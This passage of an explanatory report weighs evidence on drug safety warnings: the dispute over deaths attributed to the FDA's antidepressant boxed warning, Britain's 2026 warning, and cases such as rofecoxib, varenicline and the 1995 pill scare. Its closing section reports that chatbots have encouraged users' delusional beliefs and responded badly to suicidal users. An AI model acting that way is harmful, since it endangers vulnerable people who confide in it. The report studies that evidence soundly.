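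In a commentary for Mad in America (2025), a site critical of mainstream psychiatry, suicide researcher Martin Plöderl says that the result reverses when researchers count only poisonings recorded as intentional. He writes that these fell after the warning. Lu's group would distrust that count because hospitals changed how consistently they recorded intent. Lu, Simon and Soumerai stress in *Authors' reply to Mosholder and colleagues* (2014) that their critics accept that psychotropic poisonings overall rose.

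Both counts could be right, since total poisonings can rise while the number that hospitals label deliberate falls. Neither count reliably measures suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues also mention five other studies that found no rise in attempts or suicides as prescribing levelled off.

### The 2007 study that started the argument about deaths

The claim that the warning increased suicides seems to have begun with a 2007 paper by the statistician Robert Gibbons and colleagues, which linked a fall in SSRI prescriptions to a rise in youth suicide. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* puts the fall in prescriptions at 22%. By late 2019, Google Scholar listed 612 citations of the Gibbons paper.

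Jon Jureidini pointed out a serious flaw in the paper in a letter to the journal that December. The paper's two American graphs, one of prescriptions and one of suicides, did not cover the same period. Suicides rose in 2004, but prescriptions did not fall until 2005.

The paper blamed the deaths on lost prescriptions, but prescriptions had not yet fallen in 2004. A defender could say that people were already hearing about the risk that year, because the FDA's public advisories began in 2003, but that would not support the paper's explanation. Spielmans and colleagues add that the paper gave no statistical analysis of the American data, and that the suicide rate barely changed in 2005, when it should have kept climbing if the paper were right.

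*SSRI Prescriptions and the Rate of Suicide*, an early letter from other researchers responding to the paper, said it was "risky to draw conclusions" from isolated yearly fluctuations and recommended comparing trends across many small regions. Finding that suicide rose most where prescribing fell most would be better evidence than one national graph. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because this would be an ecological study, which compares whole populations without following individuals.

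### Where the 5,958 deaths come from

Khan, Arora and Prasad write that the warning led to 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults, which add up to 5,958. They don't explain how they got these numbers, but both are identical to estimates that Lu, Soumerai and colleagues published in 2020, based on American death certificates.

The 2020 study started from the decline in youth suicide between 1990 and 2002, when the yearly rate among people aged 10 to 19 fell from 6.4 to 4.2 deaths per 100,000, according to Psychiatric News. The researchers set aside 2003 and 2004 as a transition period and projected the earlier decline into the years after the boxed warning. They then compared this projection with the actual suicide rates from 2005 to 2010 and counted the difference as excess deaths.

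There were about 43 million adolescents in the country, so the 2,365 deaths over six years correspond to an average excess of

$$\frac{2{,}365}{6 \times 43{,}000{,}000} \times 100{,}000 \approx 0.92$$

deaths per 100,000 a year. The earlier decline was about 0.18 per 100,000 a year. If it had continued in a straight line from 4.2 in 2002, the rate would have averaged about 3.2 between 2005 and 2010. Adding the excess gives about 4.1, almost the same as in 2002.

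So for adolescents, almost all of the "excess" comes from the end of a decline. It would roughly disappear if measured against a suicide rate that stayed at its 2002 level. The estimate could still be right, since a policy that halts an improvement leads to more deaths than there would have been without it. But it depends on whether the decline of the 1990s would have continued, which nobody can observe. Extended in a straight line, that decline would reach zero suicides in about 2025, so it had to slow at some point.

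Another problem is that the young-adult figure, which makes up 60% of the total, counts deaths among people aged 20 to 24 from 2005 onward, but the boxed warning did not mention this age group until 2007. For the first two years, the estimate holds only if publicity about teenagers also affected the care of people in their early twenties, which it may well have done.

The researchers checked their result against deaths from accidental injuries, which kept falling after the warnings. That rules out a general rise in deaths among young people, but it doesn't rule out a cause that affected only suicide. They did not use older adults as a formal control group because, they argued, the warnings had reduced older adults' care too and suicide rates in that group followed a different trend.

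That choice makes the study weaker evidence by the group's own ranking. Soumerai and colleagues rate an interrupted time series as strong evidence if it has a control group and intermediate if it doesn't. They described their research as the stronger kind in their reply to Spielmans and Parry, but most of the 2020 analysis of deaths had no control group.

### Could lost treatment have caused that many deaths?

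As a rough calculation, suppose the warnings left one adolescent in 100, or 430,000 people, without an antidepressant they would otherwise have taken. That is somewhat more than the fall in the health plans. The estimated 2,365 excess deaths over six years come to 394 a year, so losing treatment would have had to add about 92 deaths a year per 100,000 of these adolescents. That is about 22 times the suicide rate of all adolescents in 2002.

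Depressed adolescents are at much higher risk than others, so such an effect isn't impossible. But the drugs would have had to prevent a great many deaths, and trials in young people have not shown that they prevent any. At the FDA's estimated rate of one extra case of suicidal thoughts or behaviour for every 50 young people treated, the same fall in prescribing would also have prevented about 8,600 cases.

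Lost prescriptions could explain the deaths only if antidepressants reduce suicide among young people, and studies that follow individual patients don't establish that they do. Dawson and Pies conclude that antidepressants appear to protect adults from suicide, but for younger people they conclude only that the drugs do not increase completed suicides. Plöderl cites observational studies that found more suicide attempts and suicides among people taking SSRIs, though confounding by indication may explain some of the difference.

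Stone, Mosholder and Hammad also doubt that the drugs work well enough. In their analysis of 232 trials, about 85% of participants given an antidepressant improved no more than they would have on a placebo. They add that about 70% of people who die by suicide have not used a mental health service in their last year, so a change in prescribing could affect only a minority of those at risk.

The figure on contact is weaker evidence against Soumerai's group than it appears, because the group argues that the warnings kept people from seeking help at all. A teenager whose parents were too frightened to consult a doctor would appear in the records as someone with no contact. The group also says it was measuring the loss of all kinds of depression care, including talking therapies, so evidence about the drugs alone can't refute its claim. This broader claim is more plausible but harder to test,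 since it no longer predicts that suicides should rise and fall with prescriptions.

### Suicides fell when prescribing fell

The years just after the boxed warning are the hardest to explain for people who blame it for youth suicides. Between early 2005 and the end of 2007, antidepressant prescribing to young people fell by about 20%, and youth suicide also fell. The table shows the sequence of events, mostly as Stone, Mosholder and Hammad describe it.

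| Period | Antidepressants for young people | Youth suicide |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s to 2003 | Rising | Falling |
| 2004 | No fall yet | Jumps |
| 2005–2007 | Down about 20% | Ages 10–14: down 46% for girls, 29% for boys. Ages 15–19: down 30% and 13% |
| 2008–2011 | Back to the 2004 level | Up from its low point, but near or below the 2004 level |
| After 2011 | Rising well past the old level | Sharp rise among girls from 2013–2014; boys' rates rise, then fall after 2018 |

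Suicides were not highest from 2005 to 2007, when prescribing was lower, and did not fall after 2011, when it was higher, as would be expected if more prescriptions meant fewer deaths. Prescriptions to adolescents aged 12 to 17 grew by a further 43% between 2016 and 2022. Over that period, boys' and girls' suicide rates moved in different directions, although prescribing to both followed similar paths.

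The percentages for 2005 to 2007 probably exaggerate the improvement. They appear to start from 2004, when suicides had jumped, and a rate often drops back after an unusually bad year. Stone, Mosholder and Hammad warn that yearly changes at ages 10 to 14 are unreliable because suicide is rare in that group. The later rise also doesn't show that antidepressants caused suicides, since worsening depression among teenagers could have increased both antidepressant use and suicides.

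In their Cato Institute reply, Khan, Arora and Prasad say the harm took time to appear. Pharmacies keep dispensing old stock after a label changes, so patients may not see the new wording for months or years. They also suggest that the fall in suicides from 2005 to 2007 may have been the end of the earlier decline.

Neither answer fits the rest of the paper's argument. Prescribing fell quickly, so doctors did not wait for new bottles. The estimate of 5,958 deaths counts excess deaths from 2005 onwards, so it requires the earlier decline to have ended immediately. If the decline continued until 2007, a large part of that total must be subtracted.

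In *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, Plöderl and Hengartner (2021) used several statistical methods to find when the trend in suicide rates changed between 1981 and 2019, without specifying the warning dates in advance. For adolescents, one method found breaks in 1989, 2002, 2007, 2015 and 2017, while another put the probability of a break in 2004–2005 below 10%. For young adults, suicides had already stopped falling in 2001, years before the warning covered them.

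This is good evidence against a large, sudden effect, but searching 39 years for a break at any date is less sensitive than testing a single date chosen in advance, as Lu's group did. The methods also found breaks at different dates. A defender of the 2020 study could point out that a break in 2002 is close to the FDA's first advisory in June 2003.

Plöderl and Hengartner accept that they can't exclude an effect, but say that any effect was probably too small to distinguish from random variation. An effect that small could still involve many people, since a change of 0.25 deaths per 100,000 in a population of 43 million is more than 100 deaths a year.

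### What Europe adds

European labels say that antidepressants should not be used to treat depression in under-18s, with some exceptions for fluoxetine in practice. This is formally stricter than the American boxed warning, so Stone, Mosholder and Hammad argue that if warnings cause suicides, Europe should have had more of them. Instead, suicide among Europeans aged 15 to 19 fell between 2011 and 2022.

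Khan, Arora and Prasad say that the same facts support their position. The European warning appears among the ordinary precautions, without a box that could alarm families, and it includes instructions for monitoring young patients if doctors decide to prescribe anyway. European prescribing also recovered after an early dip. From 2005–2006 to 2012, the share of young people taking antidepressants rose from 0.7% to 1.1% in Britain and from 0.3% to 0.5% in Germany.

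These comparisons between Europe and the United States don't help either side much. The study behind those percentages found that prescribing recovered in the United States as well, so if the recovery protected young Europeans, it should have protected young Americans too. The European suicide figures begin in 2011, when American prescribing was already back to its earlier level, so they are little use for judging the years when the warning affected care most. Britain, where the warning was strictly worded, was also an exception to Europe's generally favourable trends.

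Smaller places have produced conflicting results because they have few youth suicides. Spielmans and colleagues note that the number of Dutch suicides in Gibbons's paper was small enough to vary widely from year to year. When 2006 was added, Dutch youth suicides had fallen while prescriptions had risen. A Canadian study found a significant rise in youth suicide in Manitoba, but Aboriginal young people made up a disproportionate share of the deaths, and Spielmans and colleagues doubt that many of them had been taking antidepressants before the warning.

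The warnings and the publicity around them very probably reduced care for depressed young people, at least for several years, and there is no sign that they improved monitoring. Some deaths may have resulted. The evidence can't rule that out, but it doesn't support a figure in the thousands. Khan, Arora and Prasad concede that a direct causal link is hard to establish and propose removing the boxed warning to see what happens. But a nationwide removal would also attract publicity, and it would give researchers another before-and-after comparison, so they would still disagree about what would have happened without the change.

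### Britain adds a box of its own

On 15 October 2026 Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), announced a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour for antidepressant leaflets. The warning applies to patients of all ages (MHRA, *Antidepressants*, 2026). Patients and bereaved families had complained that the existing leaflets did not communicate the risk well enough. An expert group heard from some of them between May 2024 and July 2025 and looked at research published since 2019.

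The regulator says these risks are not new. The box will direct readers to information about suicidal thoughts elsewhere in the leaflet, and a card in or on the medicine's packaging will explain when and how to get help. From 2027, patients will also receive a separate leaflet on benefits and risks when they first discuss antidepressants with a doctor. MHRA (2026) says the aim is "not to discourage use", and the agency tells patients not to stop taking their medicine without speaking to a health professional.

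The FDA had good intentions too, but the British plan differs in ways that might help. Patients see the warning with the benefits of treatment described alongside the risks, and doctors are told to discuss suicidal thoughts at the start of treatment, at dose changes or at the next review. But a patient who already takes the drug may read the leaflet alone and stop abruptly, which was less likely with the American box.

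A proper evaluation would have to follow each step between the leaflet and any change in deaths.

| What to measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether patients notice the box, and what they think it means | A patient may read a warning about suicidal thoughts as a prediction of suicide |
| Contact with a clinician in the first weeks of treatment and after dose changes | This is the intended benefit, which American researchers barely studied |
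| New diagnoses, new prescriptions and referrals for therapy, by age and severity | A fall among severely ill patients would matter far more than a fall among mild cases |
| Patients who stop suddenly | People already in treatment have the most to lose from being frightened |
| Self-harm that hospitals record as deliberate | Counting all drug poisonings would repeat the dispute over the American data |
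| Suicide deaths | These matter most but are too rare to give a quick answer |

Researchers should publish their choice of outcomes, start date and baseline years before they see the results, since much of the American dispute is about those choices. The baseline will be hard to choose because a trend fitted to recent years could be misleading. Khan, Arora and Prasad cite a review that found antidepressant use by young people in several European countries rose by 23% to 52% during the COVID-19 period. And because the warning covers every age, there will be no unwarned group of British patients for comparison.

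The order in which the measures arrive could provide a comparison group. *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that community pharmacies may stock the patient card before manufacturers put it in their packs. If the health service chose at random which areas received the card first, researchers could compare early areas with late ones while both were exposed to the same national news. That would separate the effect of the card from the effect of the publicity, which no American study has done for the boxed warning.

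The effects of the leaflets will be similarly hard to separate, because some will also add the term "post-SSRI sexual dysfunction" for sexual problems that continue after treatment ends. A patient who stops taking the drug might be reacting to that term. Only certain antidepressants will carry it, so comparing them with the others would help show which message patients were responding to, provided researchers record when each new leaflet reached pharmacies.

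## How often do early drug alarms prove right, and what has delay cost?

Most safety signals that the FDA makes public end in a change to the drug's label, but published research has confirmed only a minority of them. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined the 603 potential signals that the agency published from its database of spontaneous reports between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 and acted on 322 of these (78%). Nearly every action included a label change, and 59 signals led to a public announcement.

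The FDA both chooses which signals to list and decides whether to act on them, so the 78% doesn't measure how often the signals proved right. As an independent check, the study searched for published research on each of the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of them, and 57 of those had relevant research. For 17 of the 57 (30%), at least one published study supported what the FDA had done. Sentinel, the FDA's system for analysing insurance claims and medical records, had relevant assessments for only four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

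### Why an unconfirmed signal can still be right

The other 40 signals were not necessarily false alarms. About 70% of the publications the search found were case reports or case series, which can't measure how much a drug raises a risk. The search also ended in November 2019, only four or five years after the signals appeared. The FDA may have relied on evidence it never published, or it may have acted without evaluating the signals thoroughly enough. The study suggests both explanations but can't show which is correct.

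Rare harms are especially hard to confirm. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of an event that normally happens to one person in 10,000 a year. Researchers would need to follow roughly 235,000 users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Few published studies are that large, so many real effects of this kind would remain unconfirmed.

The share of signals that turn out to matter also depends on whether the count starts before or after review. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* (2025) describes a pilot project that reviewed about 500 statistical signals from British primary care records. Reviewers closed more than 400 of them at the validation stage, before any full assessment. A computer-generated alert is therefore usually wrong or already explained, while a signal that has passed review by FDA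 staff usually leads to action. A dozen troubling accounts at a company with no validation process are closer to the computer-generated alert.

### Counting false alarms

Researchers have also studied alarms that somebody had called mistaken. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched for cases in which critics accused governments of regulating a risk that didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner (2013) updated the work for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as false alarms.

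Their strict definition required that a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and that later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. The full list divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 |
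| The action traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

In Hansen and Tickner's count, 32 cases have a clear verdict of real or false, and four of those (one in eight) were false alarms. Another 32 cases remain undecided. If all of them were false, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56%. With so many cases undecided, the count supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

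Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the "real" category is unreliable. He says the 2007 paper counted some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values or disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. The Scientific Alliance, a campaigning group, complains in an article for Cambridge Network that the confidence threshold was subjective. It also accuses Hansen and Tickner of treating the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism as unsettled. This is mistaken, because they list MMR among the alarms on which no regulator acted and describe the large studies that found no link.

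Hansen and Tickner exclude alarms that regulators never endorsed from their count because they were studying regulation. Such alarms can still do harm. After the MMR scare, for example, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner also acknowledge that other researchers might sort the 88 cases differently.

In one of the four accepted false alarms, the mistaken decision looked reasonable at the time. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Every new strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population and reached about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and by mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six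 deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people.

A member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea. The head of the disease-control agency and some colleagues considered it during a break and rejected it because people might die while the vaccine was being distributed. This was a serious objection, since in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the doses were used. Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong.

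### Rofecoxib and the cost of waiting

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known recent example of a missed harm. About 80 million people took it between 1999 and September 2004. Merck withdrew it that month after a trial testing whether it could prevent bowel polyps found that it nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

An earlier Merck trial, VIGOR, had raised the concern in 2000. It compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks were five times as common on rofecoxib. Merck said naproxen had protected the patients who took it, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

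A simple calculation shows how much protection the explanation required. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to reduce the risk of a heart attack to one-fifth of its normal level:

$$\frac{1}{5} = 0.20$$

That is an 80% reduction. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of about 14%. Protection of that size would make a harmless drug look only about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen.

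Jüni and colleagues also combined the results of Merck's rofecoxib trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, trials with 20,742 patients had recorded 52 heart attacks, and the risk on rofecoxib was 2.30 times that on the comparison treatments (interval 1.22 to 4.33). Another year of data hardly changed the estimate. They concluded that the drug should have come off the market several years earlier.

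Their evidence was less decisive than that conclusion suggests. The risk ratio was 2.93 in comparisons with naproxen but 1.04 in comparisons with placebo, as expected if Merck's explanation were right. A statistical test showed that this difference could be due to chance. But with only 64 heart attacks, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the interval around the placebo result ran from 0.34 to 3.12.

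Researchers later pooled all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones, and counted deaths and blood-clot events together. The ratio of risk on the drug to risk on placebo was 2.18 in December 2000, with a confidence interval that still included 1 (0.93 to 5.81). By April 2002 it was 1.39, and the interval no longer included 1 (1.07 to 1.80). So at the end of 2000 there was a strong case for ordering a placebo-controlled heart study and warning doctors. By spring 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal, anyone with access to all the data could have shown the risk without relying on comparisons with naproxen.

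The FDA acted in 2002, but weakly. According to *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, given to the Senate by a scientist in the agency's drug-safety office, the FDA added information about heart attacks to the label about 18 months after VIGOR. It put the information outside the "Warnings" section and left the high-dose version on sale. Graham said this did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose. His study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, took nearly three years and found that heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common on high-dose rofecoxib as on a rival drug, and 1.5 times as common on the low dose.

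Estimates of the harm vary widely. Graham's Kaiser study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He preferred a range of 88,000 to 139,000, based on the risks in Merck's trials, and thought 30% to 40% of those people had died, which would mean 26,000 to 55,600 deaths. Graham's superior at the FDA disputed his estimates at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). Some of the harm came before the evidence was clear, so delay caused only part of it.

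Worldwide figures need even more caution. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a potential 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events. That number comes from multiplying 80 million users by the polyp trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. But patients in that trial could take the drug daily for up to three years, while many ordinary users took it for much less time.

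Graham blamed the delay partly on the FDA's standard of proof. He thought the agency treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, like refusing to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 80%. His complaint about the burden of proof is reasonable, but the analogy misdescribes the statistics, because a result that passes the usual 5% test does not mean there is a 95% probability that the drug is harmful. In Jüni and colleagues' analysis, the evidence of harm from rofecoxib had also passed this test by the end of 2000, so the obstacle was that nobody responsible for the drug was publicly keeping a running total of that evidence.

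### Could health records have caught it sooner?

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used two methods to test whether British medical records could have revealed the problem. The first compared people who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar rofecoxib users who had not, and it detected the risk after the drug had been on the market for three years. The second compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with their use at earlier times. It detected the risk after two years, with a ratio of 3.94.

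The two-year result is probably too high because use of a newly launched drug is growing. People are therefore more likely to be taking it in a recent month than in an earlier one, even if it is harmless. With all five years of data, the ratio from the same method fell to 1.83. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found an even earlier warning in European records, with a ratio of 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000.

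In both studies, the researchers already knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have been watching hundreds of drugs and thousands of possible harms, and most alerts would have led nowhere, as they did in the British pilot project. The studies show that the records contained the signal, but not how many false alarms staff would have had to investigate to find it. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* reports that only 2.9% of more than 2,400 signals between 1986 and 2019 were based on this kind of data.

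Like rofecoxib, the diabetes drug troglitazone (Rezulin) stayed on sale in the US after others had judged it too dangerous. Graham told the Senate that it was withdrawn in Britain in December 1997 because it could cause liver failure, while Americans continued to take it until March 2000. During that time, the FDA relied on measures to manage the risk, which Graham called "utterly ineffective", and safer diabetes drugs were available. He thought the delay had probably led to thousands of severe injuries and deaths, though he gave no calculation.

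### Two boxed warnings that the FDA removed

The FDA received spontaneous reports of depression, agitation and suicidal thoughts in patients taking varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. The reports were hard to interpret because nicotine withdrawal can cause some of the same symptoms, and smokers already have higher rates of mental illness. In July 2009 the agency required a boxed warning on varenicline and on bupropion, which doctors prescribe for quitting smoking and for depression. It also required the manufacturers to run a large safety trial.

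The trial, known as EAGLES, randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or placebo. Half of them had a history of psychiatric illness. Among those without a history, 1.3% of people on varenicline had a psychiatric problem serious enough for the trial to count, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among those with a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval included increases of up to about 3.6 percentage points.

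The FDA removed both boxed warnings in December 2016. The Cato Institute article by Khan, Arora and Prasad cites this as an example of the agency correcting an overstated risk. That is fair, although the trial left some doubt about people with psychiatric illness. Bupropion still carries the separate boxed warning for antidepressants.

The mistaken warning had a downside because varenicline helps people stop smoking. In EAGLES, about 22% of people taking it did not smoke from week 9 through week 24, compared with about 9% on placebo, or roughly one extra person for every eight treated. Anyone who avoided varenicline because of the boxed warning and kept smoking faced the well-established risks of smoking instead of a doubtful risk from the drug. Nobody has a reliable count of these people.

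Menopausal hormone therapy is a more complicated case because its boxed warning was based on a large randomised trial. In July 2002, researchers stopped a trial of 16,608 women within the Women's Health Initiative, a US government study, after finding more breast cancer, heart disease, strokes and blood clots among women taking oestrogen with a progestin. The FDA required a boxed warning on oestrogen products in 2003 and announced in November 2025 that it would remove most of that warning.

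In the trial, breast cancer risk rose by 26%, or about eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. That finding has held up for the combined therapy, and Hansen and Tickner classify the link as a real risk. But participants were 63 on average, and many women who want hormone therapy are around 50. The boxed warning also covered products the trial had not tested, including low-dose vaginal oestrogen. In a separate part of the study, women who took oestrogen alone did not have more breast cancer.

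The FDA had therefore applied a real finding too broadly, rather than raising a false alarm. Hormone use among postmenopausal American women fell from about 27% in 1999 to about 5% in 2020. Much of that fall followed the news in 2002, before the box existed, so the box can't have caused all of it. Many women went without an effective treatment for hot flushes, but some probably avoided breast cancer. New breast cancer cases in the United States fell by about 7% in 2003, and some researchers attribute this to women stopping hormones.

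### A correct warning that may have done more harm than good

On 18 October 1995, Britain's drug-safety committee wrote to doctors about a group of newer contraceptive pills. Three studies, not yet published, had found that these pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots compared with older ones. The committee advised most women to change to an older pill, but not to stop in the middle of a pack. Many women saw or heard news reports before their doctors received the letter.

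Doubling the risk meant an increase from about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women to about 30 at most. About 1.5 million British women were taking the newer pills, so the number of extra clots a year was at most

$$1{,}500{,}000 \times \frac{30-15}{100{,}000} = 225$$

Only 1% to 2% of such clots are fatal, or fewer than five deaths a year. Pregnancy carries a clot risk of about 60 per 100,000, so a woman who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant had a higher risk of a clot than the small one she faced on the pill.

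Many women did stop taking the pill. Abortions in England and Wales had been falling for five years, but they rose from about 154,000 in 1995 to 168,000 in 1996. The scare may not explain the whole increase, since abortions kept rising in later years for other reasons. But the timing and size of the reversal make it hard to believe that the warning played no part.

Later research has mostly supported the committee's warning about clots. Hansen and Tickner list the episode among the real risks that critics had wrongly called false alarms. If warnings were judged only on whether the risk was real, this one would count as a success.

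### Smaller warnings and slower ones

In January 2008 the FDA announced a suicidality signal for antiepileptic drugs after pooling 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 drugs with about 44,000 patients. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 0.43% of those taking a drug and 0.24% of those on placebo, a ratio of 1.8. The agency proposed a boxed warning.

The FDA's advisers met that July and agreed without dissent that the signal was real, but they voted 14 to 4 against a boxed warning, with three abstentions. They worried that patients would stop taking the medicines that controlled their seizures, and uncontrolled seizures can be fatal. In December the FDA added the warning to the label without a box and required a leaflet for patients.

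The relative risk for antiepileptics was close to the 1.95 behind the boxed warning on antidepressants. The absolute risks were very different, with one extra case for about every 530 patients on antiepileptics and one for every 50 young people on antidepressants. Khan, Arora and Prasad include antiepileptics in a "long history of correcting such errors", but the advisers prevented the boxed warning, so there was nothing to correct. No one has settled whether the risk applies to the whole class, since later trials of newer antiepileptics have not shown it.

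GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which people take for diabetes and weight loss, raised a similar concern in July 2023. Iceland's regulator had received three reports of thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the European Medicines Agency began a review that soon covered about 150 reports. The agency asked companies for more data and examined studies of health records, but did not add a warning while it investigated. In April 2024 its safety committee concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link.

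The FDA reached a similar preliminary view in January 2024 but said it could not rule out a small risk. It later pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with about 108,000 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* reports that a broad search of Sentinel for unexpected harms from semaglutide found no new signal.

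In the United States, the weight-loss versions already carried a warning about suicidal thoughts when the FDA investigated, whereas Europe investigated before issuing any warning. The US warning had been there since those versions were approved, because of experience with earlier weight-loss drugs. The diabetes versions had none. In January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the warning.

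### What separated the better outcomes from the worse

| Case | Early evidence | Response | Later evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | 12 ill soldiers and theories about flu cycles | Mass vaccination | No epidemic | Cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, some fatal |
| Contraceptive pill, 1995 | Three unpublished studies | Urgent letter to doctors | Mostly confirmed the clot risk | Unwanted pregnancies and abortions |
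| Rofecoxib, 2000–2004 | One trial with five times as many heart attacks | Weak label change, then withdrawal | Confirmed the risk | Thousands of heart attacks, by most estimates |
| Hormone therapy, 2003–2025 | A large randomised trial | Boxed warning on oestrogen products | Confirmed some risks, mainly for some women and products | Women who went without treatment |
| Antiepileptics, 2008 | 199 pooled trials | Ordinary warning and patient leaflet | Mixed | Poorly measured |
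| Varenicline, 2009–2016 | Spontaneous reports | Boxed warning and a required trial | No significant increase | Smokers who didn't use an effective drug |
| GLP-1 drugs, 2023–2026 | About 150 reports | Investigation, with an older US warning in place | No increase found | Probably small |

The strength of the early evidence does not explain these outcomes very well. The early evidence of harm from varenicline and the GLP-1 drugs was weak, but regulators eventually reached a fairly clear answer on each. The evidence on contraceptive pills was better and the warning was correct, but the outcome was poor.

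A planned study made a large difference. When the FDA put a boxed warning on varenicline, it also ordered a trial to test whether the warning was justified. Settling the question still took seven years, which is a long time to leave a doubtful warning on a useful drug. After VIGOR, nobody ran a trial designed to measure rofecoxib's heart risk, and the answer came from a study of bowel polyps. Hansen and Tickner recommend building re-evaluation into the original decision, so that regulators can change course when the evidence changes. Without such a plan, a warning can last for decades. The boxed warning on hormone therapy stayed for more than 22 years, although researchers had raised doubts about how broadly it applied long before it was removed.

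The pill scare shows the danger of announcing a relative risk by itself. "Twice the risk" was accurate, but women couldn't tell from it that the extra risk was about one in 7,000 a year and smaller than the risk in pregnancy. Including those figures would have taken almost no effort and might have prevented some of the harm. The advisers on antiepileptics had seen the absolute risks when they chose a weaker warning, though the danger of untreated seizures may have influenced them just as much.

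The harm from withdrawing a drug early also depends on what people can use instead. Most people taking rofecoxib could have used an older painkiller, though some of those are harder on the stomach, so withdrawing it early would probably have done limited harm. Smokers had fewer good substitutes for varenicline. A safe alternative only helps if people switch to it, though. Women on the newer pills could have switched to an older one, as officials advised, but thousands seem to have stopped taking the pill altogether.

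These cases are not a random sample. Rofecoxib is famous because so many people may have died, and the 1995 pill warning because the abortions appeared in national statistics. Hardly anyone writes about label changes that prevented a few injuries or that everyone ignored. The FDA made 319 label changes in response to the signals in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*. A researcher who picked 50 of those at random and tracked what happened to prescribing and to patients would learn more about the usual results of acting early than by studying the famous cases.

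## How strong is the evidence that chatbots harm mental health?

Researchers have collected conversations in which chatbots encourage delusional beliefs or respond badly to suicidal users. They know much less about how often such conversations make someone ill, or whether the same people would have become ill anyway. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on possible harms and concluded that nobody knows how often most of these harms occur. Only seven dealt with AI-associated delusions (the press calls them "AI psychosis"), which are delusional beliefs that arise or grow during sustained chatbot use, whatever the cause. Six were theoretical, and the other tested chatbots on simulated users.

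### How many people are exposed

Even a tiny risk would affect many people if enough of them confide in chatbots. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet make significant emotional or social use of AI.

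RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that the share of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a year. Reports of harm would therefore rise even if the risk to each user stayed the same. Coincidental cases would also become more common. If a fifth of young people confide in chatbots, roughly a fifth of those who develop psychosis for unrelated reasons will also have confided in one, and their families will find the conversations.

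Psychiatrists most need to know how many of their patients use chatbots, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that there are few estimates for clinical populations.

### What lawsuits and case reports can establish

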